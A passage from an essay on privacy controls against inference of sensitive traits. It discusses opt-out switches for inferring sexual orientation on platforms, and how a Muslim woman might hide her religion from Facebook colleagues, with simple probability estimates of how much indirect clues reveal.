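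Neither Meta's list of user controls nor Consumer Reports' guide describes such a switch, though Meta's list leaves out its privacy and advertising controls, which the guide covers only in part. Users can tell Meta not to target ads by the relationship status on their profile, but they supplied that information themselves. The nearest thing to a switch is very recent. In *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, Bell (2026) reports that American teenagers can turn off Instagram's algorithm, a change Meta made as part of a settlement with state attorneys general. Turning off recommendations removes one use of an inference, but Meta could still make the inference for other purposes.

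A ban on labeling people by sensitive traits would be fairly easy to write and check, and it would have stopped Facebook from listing "Homosexuality" among a man's interests. But a system could still learn, without using any such label, that people who watch certain videos also like certain other videos.

A stronger switch would require the results to be independent of the trait, so that gay and straight users who turned it on saw the same mix of ads and videos. Testing this would require knowing who is gay, so the platform could not check its own compliance without the information it had promised not to infer. Volunteers could solve this by telling an independent auditor their orientation and sharing what the platform showed them. The switch would also make the service worse for gay users who enjoy what it recommends, so it would have to be optional.

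But if the switch is optional, the choice to use it can itself reveal a sensitive trait. If gay men turn it on five times as often as straight men do, the probability that a man who uses it is gay rises from 4.3% to about 18%. To honour the switch, a platform would have to ignore this information, which a dishonest platform could use to improve its guesses. Turning the switch on for everyone by default would avoid the problem, at some cost to the companies that sell the ads.

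### Hiding religion from colleagues

A Muslim woman with 200 Facebook friends might want to keep her religion from the 15 who are colleagues, though her other friends know it. She could hide the "religious views" field from those 15, put them on a list, and set her default audience to "Friends except" that list. Or she could put them on Facebook's restricted list, where they would see only her public posts and those she tags them in. According to eSafety, Facebook would not notify them.

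This works, but it also hides posts that have nothing to do with religion, such as those about her new kitchen. Colleagues who used to comment on her holidays will now find an empty page. So she goes back to sharing most posts with everyone and excludes her colleagues only when a post is about religion. She has to remember to do this each time, and all her friends, including her colleagues, can still see her older posts.

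Suppose a woman has hidden every direct statement of her religion, but her colleagues can still see a charity she supports, a photograph of a late family dinner during Ramadan, and a friend list with many Muslim names. Each clue is twice as common among Muslims as among other people, and one in ten people in her city is Muslim. If the clues are independent, a colleague who combined them would estimate a 47% chance that she is Muslim. Hiding the friend list would lower this to 31%, and hiding the photograph as well would lower it to 18%.

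She could hide the list today, if she thought of it. A topic rule might catch the photograph, if the software recognised the meal. Changing the caption from "iftar with my parents" to "dinner with my parents" would help, but the time of day and the date would remain. A warning could point out all three clues and would probably be the most useful of these tools for her, since she already knows her religion and doesn't mind software on her own phone inferring it.

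A friend might comment "Eid Mubarak!" on a user's photograph of her kitchen, which her colleagues can see. She can delete the comment, but her colleagues may read it first. If the friend posts the greeting on his own page and tags her, his settings determine who can read it. Joint control would hide the post from her colleagues and from everyone else who isn't on both his and her audience lists.

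Two of her colleagues are also close friends who already know. Any rule about "colleagues" has to either include or exempt them, and neither is quite right. Most of the 15 are probably direct connections on LinkedIn, who can browse her other connections unless she has changed the default there too.

Audience settings themselves reveal information to the platform. If a user hides her religion from colleagues, the platform can infer that she has a religion and that people at her workplace might mind.

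Most people's colleagues don't run a model on their profiles. Hiding a user's explicit statements about religion and her friend list may well be enough to keep such colleagues from learning her religion, although a determined person with a language model could infer more. The setting should be called "Hide posts about religion from colleagues" rather than "Hide my religion from colleagues," because a platform can hide posts but can't stop colleagues from inferring her religion from other evidence, such as her skipping lunch during Ramadan.
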